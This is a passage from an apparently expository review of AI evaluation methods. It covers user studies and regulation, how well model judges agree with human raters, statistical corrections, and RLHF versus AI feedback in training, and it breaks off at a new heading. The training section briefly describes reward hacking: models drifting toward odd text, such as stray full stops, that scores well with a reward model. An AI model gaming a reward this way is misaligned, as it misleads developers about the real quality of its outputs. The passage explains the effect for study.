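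Both teams made their experiments more realistic by not asking for consent. People may behave differently if they know that a comment comes from an AI system or that they are in an experiment. Researchers can sometimes get consent in general terms and explain the study's exact purpose afterwards. But consent is still hardest to reconcile with research in real settings, which Bo and colleagues' respondents most wanted to do more often.

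### Advisers, journals and regulators

Survey respondents gave concerns about publication and careers some of their lowest ratings, but several interviewees described strong pressure. One student's adviser cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" questions about people while making the PhD look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee's mentors opposed working with human subjects. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

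These accounts show how the pressure works, but not how common it is. Survey respondents may also have reported some of it as "lack of collaborators or advisers", which averaged 1.7, since that heading covers unsupportive advisers. Junior researchers are the most exposed because they depend on the people around them for both permission and money. Conferences don't make up for a reluctant adviser either, since most of the explainability papers they accept contain no user study.

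A regulator can change these incentives by expecting evidence of how people use a product. In guidance from 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of medical devices that could cause serious harm if used incorrectly to test the finished product with representative users. Participants carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions, and the agency recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group, such as nurses and patients. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, would have to find out whether patients can set the right dose, even if the pump delivers doses accurately.

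Fifteen people are enough to reveal common mistakes. If one user in ten makes a particular error, the chance that at least one participant will make it is:

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79, or 79%

A test this small has only a 14% chance of revealing an error that one user in a hundred makes. It also can't show whether patients with the device end up healthier than patients without it. But it does ensure that the manufacturer has watched people use the product before selling it. Developers generally aren't expected to run such tests on a chatbot they don't present as a medical product, even though many people ask it for medical advice. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with users before anyone deploys such systems to the public for healthcare.

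The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. The Code lists human uplift studies as one possible evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and attempts to make a model misbehave. A developer can follow the Code without running an uplift study if its other evaluations are rigorous enough. The Code is concerned with large-scale risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so an uplift study for that purpose would measure how much a model helps an attacker. The developer might still not know how well the model serves patients.

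Requiring user studies would not guarantee useful ones. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers include a few participants to make their work look better founded than it is.

### The case against running more

Some researchers doubt that many existing studies were worth running. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees, who works in policy, described trials of people working with AI as poorly designed and badly controlled. Another complained that some studies use methods that can't answer their research questions. The review of 607 explainability papers found similar problems. A poor study is also harmful because readers may give it more credit than a benchmark just for involving people.

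Many of the studies are very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Among the biological ones, Anthropic's laboratory study had eight participants, the Los Alamos study had ten, a study of novices had 57, and OpenAI's trial had 100 (50 experts and 50 students). At Los Alamos, four of the five people with the chatbot completed the task within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it, a difference of one person.

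User studies can also lack independent participants. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomized study of whether AI agents help researchers reproduce the computations in published papers. All five participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using AI. The team published detailed logs of the participants' sessions so that others could check for bias. They also acknowledged that five people and 20 papers were too few to show whether the benefit varied between fields.

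Raising the standard would also raise the price. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that the field has almost no agreed standards and proposes 33 guidelines. For new causal claims, they replace the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with 0.005, which makes it harder to mistake chance for a real effect. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. The number of participants they need is proportional to the square of the sum of two values from the normal distribution, one for the significance threshold and one for the 80%. The stricter threshold therefore multiplies the sample by:

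(2.81 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)² = 1.7

A trial that needed 1,000 people would need about 1,700. The increase is affordable with online volunteers, but it could end a project that needs lawyers or biologists.

The sceptics are right that a small trial of an old model is a poor way to decide which current model is best. But studies don't have to be small. Those that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had worked on had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000. Some findings also remain useful after the model is replaced. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, the chatbot kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The team solved the problem by changing to another model, but it had learned that beginners can get stuck when applying general instructions to a particular machine. Romero-Severson and colleagues think such observations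 matter more than statistical significance in studies of this kind. Developers can use detailed observations of ten people to decide where to look for problems, but not to estimate how often those problems occur.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running one or a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps or misleads people, then building a benchmark from the findings that evaluators can run on every new model. This would spread the cost of the human research over many releases. The benchmark would stay valid only while people used the systems in much the same way, and the researchers warn that a change of interface could alter the results.

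Companies often release a product to some customers before others, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested comparing the customers who already have it with those still waiting. This is a cheaper way to study real users because the company is already paying for the release. If the order of release is unrelated to the customers' abilities or motivation, the comparison works much like a randomized trial. However, academics would need the companies to coordinate with them and share data. Paskov and colleagues approached people in industry several times for their own interviews, and one agreed to take part.

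## How closely model judges match human raters

A model judge either scores a single output or picks the better of two, often with the option of declaring a tie. Zheng and colleagues described both formats in an early and much-cited paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The judge's prompt may include a rubric and a reference answer.

Pairwise comparison takes far more work than single scoring when there are many systems. For each question, 20 systems require 20 single scores but 190 comparisons, or 380 if the judge sees every pair in both orders. However, single scores can miss a small difference between two good answers, and they may also shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

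### The case for model judges

People are slow at comparing answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from systems of clearly different quality, and 10.4 minutes when one system had written both. At the slower rate, one person would need about 87 hours for 500 comparisons. A model judge can finish them the same day at a small fraction of the cost.

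A model judge is also easier to reuse than a group of human raters. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that relies on expert evaluators, acknowledges that another group of experts would produce different numbers. Adding new models also gets harder over time, because the organisation loses access to the people who rated the old ones. A researcher who keeps the same judge and prompt can grade next year's systems the same way as this year's, as long as the company that hosts the judge doesn't change or withdraw it.

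Judges also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least on some tasks. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) quotes 85% agreement on MT-Bench between Zheng and colleagues' judges and expert raters. Feng and colleagues report 63% agreement between people on the same benchmark. The 85% leaves out ties, while the 63% appears to include them, so the two figures are probably not comparable and the gap may not mean that the judges did better than people.

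*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. Experts and a model judge compared pairs of research reports that AI systems had produced. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Suppose that one report in each pair really was better, that each expert picked it 70% of the time, and that the experts made their mistakes independently. Two experts would then agree in

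0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, or 58%

of cases, which matches the result. Even a perfect judge would agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time, so 68% would be almost as high as possible. However, the study used only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%. The experts may also have shared some mistakes, such as a weakness for confident writing, in which case a judge could match them by making the same ones.

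### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can make a judge look much better than it is. Suppose a judge and a rater each compare answer A with answer B in 100 cases. Each picks A 80 times, and they agree in 80 cases:

| | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 70 | 10 |
| Judge picks B | 10 | 10 |

If they had made their choices independently, both would have picked A in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have picked B in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

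(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

In the table, the judge picked B in only half of the 20 cases where the rater preferred B. If A is the old version of a chatbot and B is the new one, the judge misses half of the improvements that the rater sees. If the judge and the rater had each picked A in half of the cases, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

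Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 models as judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items where the label depends on which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer. These are the kappas for six of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
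|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |

Across three generations of OpenAI models, judges became much better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting experts' preferences. Disagreement among the experts may limit how well any judge can do on MT-Bench. Choosing a judge from one benchmark is also risky, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even, so some judges might do better in normal use.

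Gemini 3.1 Pro has a raw agreement of 85% with experts on MT-Bench but a kappa of 0.511. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because the possible verdicts are A, B and tie. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.511 would correspond to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. Anyone who quotes the 85% should therefore mention the ties as well as chance.

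### Expert and interpretive tasks

Rubrics can break a difficult judgement into smaller ones. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and a model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, applied rubrics to six models' answers to 50 legal tasks. On individual rubric items, the judge agreed with the experts 79.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%. The best judges on MT-Bench had higher raw agreement but a lower kappa. Because the experts and the judge used the same rubrics, the result shows that the judge can apply a lawyer's criteria but doesn't show whether it could have chosen those criteria itself.

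Agreement can vary widely within a task. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study by Kumar and colleagues that compared models with experts on 21 aspects of empathic communication. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than near misses, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. An average over the 21 aspects would hide the ones where models and experts agreed little beyond chance.

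In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested judgements that leave more to interpretation. Five models read interviews with mathematics teachers and wrote one-sentence interpretations of what each speaker meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences, and three people rated each of 60 of them. When the researchers compared models, the judge's scores followed the broad direction of the human ratings but differed substantially in size. On individual excerpts, its scores for correctness and faithfulness went wrong mainly where the meaning was subtle or not literal.

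Han and colleagues conclude that model judges are better at eliminating weak models than at replacing human raters. The evidence for even that limited use is weak, because people rated only 12 sentences from each model. The judge and the raters also used different criteria, which may explain some of their disagreement. The judge scored qualities such as correctness and coherence, while the raters scored accuracy of interpretation and preservation of nuance.

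### Position, length and self-preference

Some of a judge's errors are systematic. For example, a judge may favour whichever answer comes first (or second). Researchers can test for this by presenting every pair in both orders, because a judge without this bias would then pick the answer shown first half the time. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge was from half on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.002, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 0.192, which means it chose its favoured position about 69% of the time.

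A judge can have a low average position bias and still give many unstable verdicts, because the times it favours the first answer cancel out the times it favours the second. Researchers therefore also count how often a judge changes its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. GPT-4o-mini had a position bias of only 0.047 on MT-Bench, but it changed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs there and on 38% of pairs in JudgeBench.

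Feng and colleagues built a test of this kind of inconsistency that needs no human ratings. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had the judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders. They also looked for contradictions across pairs, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and counted how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. In the harder version, one model wrote all six answers, so the differences between them were small. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best of the thirteen general-purpose models tested, gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of these cases. Developers face the same difficulty when they train a model on a judge's verdicts, because the judge often compares several answers from that model.

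A common remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judgments and gives no preference on the pairs that are difficult for the judge. Feng and colleagues found that having the judge write its own rubric before comparing answers reduced inconsistency between orders by 16.1%. Panels of several judges improved results by up to 15%. Scoring one output at a time avoids order effects but has the weaknesses of single scores. Giving judges tools such as web search may help where they lack information, but in a comparison on three benchmarks, You and colleagues found uneven gains among five judges that carry out their own checks.

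Consistency between repeated runs is a much easier test to pass than agreement with human raters. A judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Among the judges Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also had the largest position bias.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same pattern with single scores. Two judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers three times each from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average human rating (0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen), and were on average 23 and 10 points too high. The nine human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap.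 The low correlations are weak evidence about current large judges, though, because both judges were small and a tiny, outdated model wrote the answers.

Judges may also prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues tested this by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, much smaller than the effects researchers reported in 2023. They warn that they used only one set of instructions for comparing answers. The test also ignores quality. If the longer answers in a benchmark tend to be better, a fair judge will prefer them and appear biased. If they tend to be worse, a judge's bias towards length could offset its preference for quality and leave a correlation near zero. A more direct test would be to pad an answer with repetition and see whether the judge prefers the padded version.

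Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that gives its own answers high scores may be biased or may have written good answers. Researchers need human ratings of the same answers to check whether the judge favours them more than people do. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which covers judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, cites evidence that models recognise and favour their own writing. It also cites later work that linked the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to whether a related model wrote it. Choosing a judge from a different company may therefore not remove the bias.

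### Are the human raters any better?

Defenders of model judges can reply that people have similar faults. Feng and colleagues applied their consistency test to people, who gave inconsistent verdicts on 33% of pairs in complex tasks, more than the best models did. They also note that raters can miss small errors in long answers and may favour answers that confirm their own false beliefs. The earlier studies of medical chatbots showed that raters can find inaccurate advice as trustworthy as a doctor's.

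This is a good reply to anyone who thinks model judges' inconsistency must make them worse than people. But it also weakens the main evidence for the judges, because matching human ratings proves less if those ratings are unreliable. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, make this point in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it claims to measure. Researchers usually validate judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores (convergent validity), which is convincing only if the human scores measure the right thing.

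Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a widely used collection of summaries with human ratings. Raters saw five summaries together and scored them from 1 to 5 on qualities including fluency, which their instructions defined as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Researchers who later tested model judges on the same summaries used other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Some had the judge compare two summaries, while others had it score one at a time. Under these conditions, judges' and raters' scores may correlate highly because both reflect general quality, so a high correlation doesn't show that either can distinguish fluency from other qualities.

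In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics without using human ratings made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. Agreement among model judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The paper also notes that disagreement among physicians limits what any judge can achieve on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

Sometimes raters disagree because more than one rating is reasonable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 model judges grade 15 answers to questions from the Thai bar exam. Where the rules determined how to grade, all 29 agreed fairly well, at 0.75 on a measure similar to kappa for larger groups. Where the rules did not cover how to grade, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the judges overwhelmingly matched the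 majority's. Researchers who choose the judge that agrees most with such a panel will also adopt the majority's reading, although the minority's may be just as defensible.

Researchers can avoid this by keeping every rating instead of only the majority verdict. Two doctors may reasonably disagree about whether someone with a mild headache should see a doctor today or later in the week. If researchers ask each doctor to mark every recommendation they would accept, they can count the judge as wrong only when it chooses one that none of them accepted. They should also report how the doctors were divided, because a judge that always chooses the majority's answer gives a false impression of consensus. If the doctors disagree only because the rubric is vague, researchers can clarify it and collect new ratings.

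### High agreement and wrong rankings

Even if the human ratings are correct, a judge that usually agrees with them can still rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge agrees with expert raters on 90% of each system's answers. The experts accept 70% of system X's answers and 75% of system Y's, so Y is better. If the judge's mistakes are all wrong acceptances for X and wrong rejections for Y, X scores 80% and Y scores 65%, and the judge ranks X first.

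Dorner and colleagues show that a high agreement rate alone doesn't guarantee that a judge ranks systems correctly. With an agreement rate of r, the judge's average score can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction, so a ranking is only guaranteed if the systems differ by more than 2(1 − r). The best systems often differ by one or two percentage points. To guarantee the right order at a difference of two points, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on every system. This is the worst case, and most judges will do better.

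A related problem appears when the judge is weaker than the systems it grades. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other systems by how often their answers match its own. System X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a total of 85. It agrees with the judge on those 80 and on the 15 that both got wrong, so it scores 95. System Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a total of 95, but it agrees with the judge on only 85 questions and scores 85. The judge ranks X above Y, although Y is more accurate, because a system loses a point for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

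Real systems don't follow this pattern exactly, but Dorner and colleagues found something similar when Llama 3 70B graded the ten best systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge was 79% accurate, and its ranking differed considerably from the correct one.

### Correcting a judge with human ratings

Researchers can estimate a judge's bias by having people rate a random sample of the same outputs, then subtract it. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 replies from a medical chatbot. Doctors rate another 200 replies, chosen at random, and accept 70% of them. The judge accepts 78% of these 200. It is therefore too generous by about 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is:

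0.80 + (0.70 − 0.78) = 0.72, or 72%

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method as prediction-powered inference in 2023, but Chaganty and colleagues had proposed an essentially equivalent one in 2018.

The general version adds a weight, w, that determines how much the judge influences the result. If H is the human score and J is the judge's score, the estimate is:

average H in the small sample + w × (average J in the large sample − average J in the small sample)

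Setting w = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting w = 0 ignores the judge. Both samples are random, so the judge's average should differ between them only by sampling error. The part in brackets is therefore zero on average, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed w, however bad the judge is.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. If the small sample happens to contain unusually good replies, the judge's average will also be higher there than in the large sample, and the formula lowers the estimate. When the number of judged replies is unlimited, the judge's average in the large sample has no sampling error. With n human ratings, the variance of the estimate is then:

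[Var(H) − 2w × Cov(H, J) + w² × Var(J)] ÷ n

This is smallest when w = Cov(H, J) ÷ Var(J). Substituting that value gives:

Var(H) × (1 − ρ²) ÷ n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. Human ratings alone would give a variance of Var(H) ÷ n. Using the judge therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of human ratings by 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²).

| Correlation (ρ) | Saving factor | Human ratings needed instead of 200 |
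|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 38 |

The judge and rater in the earlier table agreed on 80% of cases, but the correlation between their choices is only 0.375. The saving factor is 1.16, so the researchers would still need 172 of the 200 human ratings. Without the optimal weight, a judge with such a low correlation could make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone.

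*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a different approach and models how often the judge accepts good and bad outputs. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If it accepts 80% of all replies, the true share of good ones must be:

(0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.77, or 77%

The two acceptance rates must be accurate for the system being tested. If they were measured on an older chatbot whose mistakes were easier to spot, the judge may accept more of the new chatbot's bad replies, which would make the result too high.

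### The limit for judges of better systems

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at most halve the number of ground-truth labels an evaluation needs. This situation is common because developers most need to evaluate new systems, which may be better than any available judge.

The proof assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and that people rate a random sample. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the correct ratings at least half the time, but no more often than the graded system is right. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5. This limit applies to any unbiased method that uses only the scores, and judging more outputs does not remove it.

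For example, a system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 100. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and the saving factor is 1.8. If the judge's 10 mistakes are instead to accept all the wrong answers, it approves everything and saves nothing, even though its agreement is 90% in both cases.

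The limit doesn't apply when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge can check whether a reply tells the patient to call an ambulance even if it couldn't have diagnosed the haemorrhage. In an extension of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades can have a saving factor of up to 4. The theorem also usually doesn't cover contests between two systems. Evenly matched systems each win about half the time, so any judge that agrees with human raters more than 50% of the time counts as "more accurate" than the system. But when verdicts are evenly divided, 85% agreement gives a correlation of 0.7 and a saving factor of 1.96, so the judge still saves no more than half of the human ratings.

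In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues measured savings below a factor of 2 in nearly every case, and often far below it on MMLU. The main exception was a strong judge grading a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its uncertainty as a probability improved the results, but the factor stayed below 2 when the graded model was better than the judge. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges will have different correlations, but the theorem will still apply to the newest systems if judges and the systems they grade improve together.

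### Planning a study with both

Kim uses the same statistics to plan a study in advance. Researchers often collect some human ratings, check that the judge agrees with them, and then discard them and use only the judge. Kim proposes a two-stage design instead. The judge rates all N outputs, people rate a random n of them, and the final estimate uses both. If a study with human ratings alone would need n* of them, the required numbers follow from this equation (a rearrangement of Kim's):

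1 ÷ n* = (1 − ρ²) ÷ n + ρ² ÷ N

Suppose n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70, a correlation of about 0.84. The study needs 93 human ratings if the judge rates 400 outputs, and 65 if it rates 2,000. However many outputs the judge rates, the study needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 human ratings. These examples assume a very good judge. The better of Tiwari's two small judges had a correlation of 0.34, which would raise the minimum to 177. For a judge within Dorner and colleagues' limit, the minimum would be 100.

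Researchers can also collect more human ratings for outputs where the judge matches human raters less closely. In one of Kim's examples, 1,000 outputs are split evenly between an easier type, where ρ² is 0.8, and a harder type, where it is 0.3. The best allocation is 33 human ratings for the easier type and 61 for the harder one, or 94 in total. Sampling both types at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is small. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%.

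The design replaces an arbitrary threshold for acceptable agreement with a calculation of how many human ratings are needed. This would be an improvement, since Mei and colleagues found no power analysis in the papers they read closely. But researchers have to estimate ρ² before the study begins, usually from a small pilot. If a pilot with 50 outputs gives 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.82, and the minimum number of human ratings from 94 down to 36. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value. The design also treats human ratings as the gold standard, and Kim acknowledges that it doesn't solve the problem of unreliable raters.

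### From ratings to users

With enough human ratings, these methods can estimate what raters would think of a system's outputs, but not what happens to the people who use the system. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish convergent validity from predictive validity, which a score has if it predicts an observable outcome that matters. For a medical chatbot, that outcome could be whether users choose the right course of action.

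In principle, researchers could use the same formula for this. H would be whether each user made the right decision, and J would be the judge's score for the conversation. The saving would depend on the correlation between the two, which researchers can measure only by observing users, not from the judge's agreement with raters. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the chatbots almost always named a relevant condition when tested without users. A judge that checked for this would have accepted nearly all of their answers, so its scores would have varied too little to predict which users would make the wrong decision.

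## Training on feedback from people and from models

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in evaluation, where they distort a score. Training changes the system's behaviour to get better verdicts, so the system can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly approves of.

### RLHF step by step

Developers usually begin with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. This model writes two answers to each prompt, and a rater picks the better one. A reward model learns from thousands of these choices to give any answer a score. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

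The reward model learns by reducing this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, and σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. That number is the reward model's estimate of how likely a rater is to prefer the first answer.

Suppose someone describes a sudden violent headache. One answer tells them to call an ambulance and scores 2. Another tells them to lie down in a dark room and scores 1. If the rater preferred the ambulance, the difference is 1 and the loss is:

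−log σ(1) = −log 0.73 = 0.31

If the rater preferred the dark room, the difference is −1 and the loss is larger:

−log σ(−1) = −log 0.27 = 1.31

Training also adjusts the two scores about 2.7 times as strongly in the second case, because the reward model predicted the rater's choice incorrectly. The formula doesn't account for medical accuracy, so a rater who prefers the dark-room answer trains the reward model to score that answer higher.

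The loss depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. If both answers are dangerous, the reward model learns from the comparison which one the rater disliked less, but not that both are bad.

In the last step, the language model learns to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

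The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers. The number β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. Without this penalty, the model may drift towards odd text that happens to score well, which is known as reward hacking. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes what may have been a harmless case. The trained models often added stray full stops or spaces to the end of a summary, and the researchers had to remove them before showing the summaries to raters.

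If training found the best possible balance, each answer's probability would be its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, a slight difference in reward can therefore change the model's behaviour a great deal.

### Replacing the rater with a model

RLAIF changes only the source of the preferences. Lee and colleagues at Google gave a language model a Reddit post and two summaries of it, asked it to explain which was better, and then measured how likely it was to answer "1" or "2". Because the order of the summaries affected its choice, they repeated the process with the order reversed and averaged the results. If the model gave a summary a 70% chance of being better in one order and 50% in the other, the label would be 60%. The reward model was trained on these percentages, so it could distinguish slight preferences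 from strong ones.

Constitutional AI adds written principles and has two stages, according to the 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. For example, if a user asks how to read a partner's messages secretly and the first draft explains how, the model uses a principle about privacy to identify the problem, then writes a new answer that declines to help. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices help to train a reward model.

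When a model does the labelling, people still choose the principles, occasionally with help from members of the public, and decide whether the finished system is good enough to release. They also wrote most of the text from which the labelling model learned. But they can have very little influence on individual verdicts. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) guided a small Llama 2 model with principles as simple as "best for humanity". The model first answered the prompt itself, then used its own answer as a reference when criticising the candidate responses. A principle that short settles hardly any disputes, so the verdicts must depend mostly on what the model has already learned.

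### Comparing the two kinds of feedback

Anthropic's first Constitutional AI model did better than supervised fine-tuning alone, but its reward model had learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences. Lee and colleagues point out that this left open whether AI feedback could replace human feedback. They took answer pairs that people had already labeled with their preferences and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

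Three human raters ranked each set of answers without knowing how the models had been trained. The table shows how often raters preferred the first model to the second, before and after a statistical correction for answer length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
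| RLHF against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Feedback from models worked about as well as feedback from people. For summaries, though, length accounts for more than half of the improvement over the starting model. Both trained models wrote summaries of just over 160 characters on average, compared with 132 before training. Raters may have liked the extra information or just the length, and correcting for length doesn't show which.

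On a third task, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. This is the clearest result in favor of AI feedback, but a chatbot could score 100% on this measure by refusing every request.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The model figure is based on GPT-4's 2023 prices and two requests per pair, one for each order. The human figure is based on a person reading 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words. At these rates, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary collection would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and uses the price of ordinary annotation work. Doctors would cost far more, and GPT-4's 2023 price is a poor guide to what a model costs now.

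A less prominent result in the same paper casts doubt on the usual practice of choosing a judge by how well it predicts human preferences. The reward models trained on AI labels predicted those preferences less accurately (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries), yet they produced equally good summarisers. Lee and colleagues also compared AI labels from a basic prompt with labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The basic prompt led to a more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred the summaries from the language model trained with the detailed-prompt reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the language model trained with it. During training, the language model starts to write answers unlike any in that set.

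Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and having a language model score each new answer directly from 1 to 10. For helpful dialogue, the scoring model was the same one they were about to train. Raters still preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. A model can evidently learn something from its own scores, presumably because it can recognise a better answer more reliably than it can write one.

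### Copying a strong model instead

A developer with access to a strong model could also have it write the example answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared this with RLAIF in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, many open-source developers fine-tuned their models on answers from GPT-3.5 and then collected preferences from the stronger GPT-4. When Sharma and colleagues did this with several models, the preferences usually added more than 10 percentage points to the win rate against an older OpenAI model. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without any preferences, did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing.

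One reason is that a judge can only choose between the answers it is given. Developers typically have the model in training write both answers, but Sharma and colleagues got better results when one came from the model that had supplied the examples. When that model was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 could pick the better of the two answers, but the choices didn't include an answer from GPT-4 itself, which would probably have been better than both.

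GPT-4 or Claude also judged which model won, using the same prompt as in training. This should have favoured the models trained on their preferences, which makes the result more convincing. No human raters took part, so "better" means only that GPT-4 or Claude rated the output higher.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to RLHF. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so collecting their preferences uses their time efficiently. But a model may need more computation to read two long answers than to write one. Copying another model's answers also requires a stronger model, which a company training the most capable model doesn't have.

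### Rubrics as rewards

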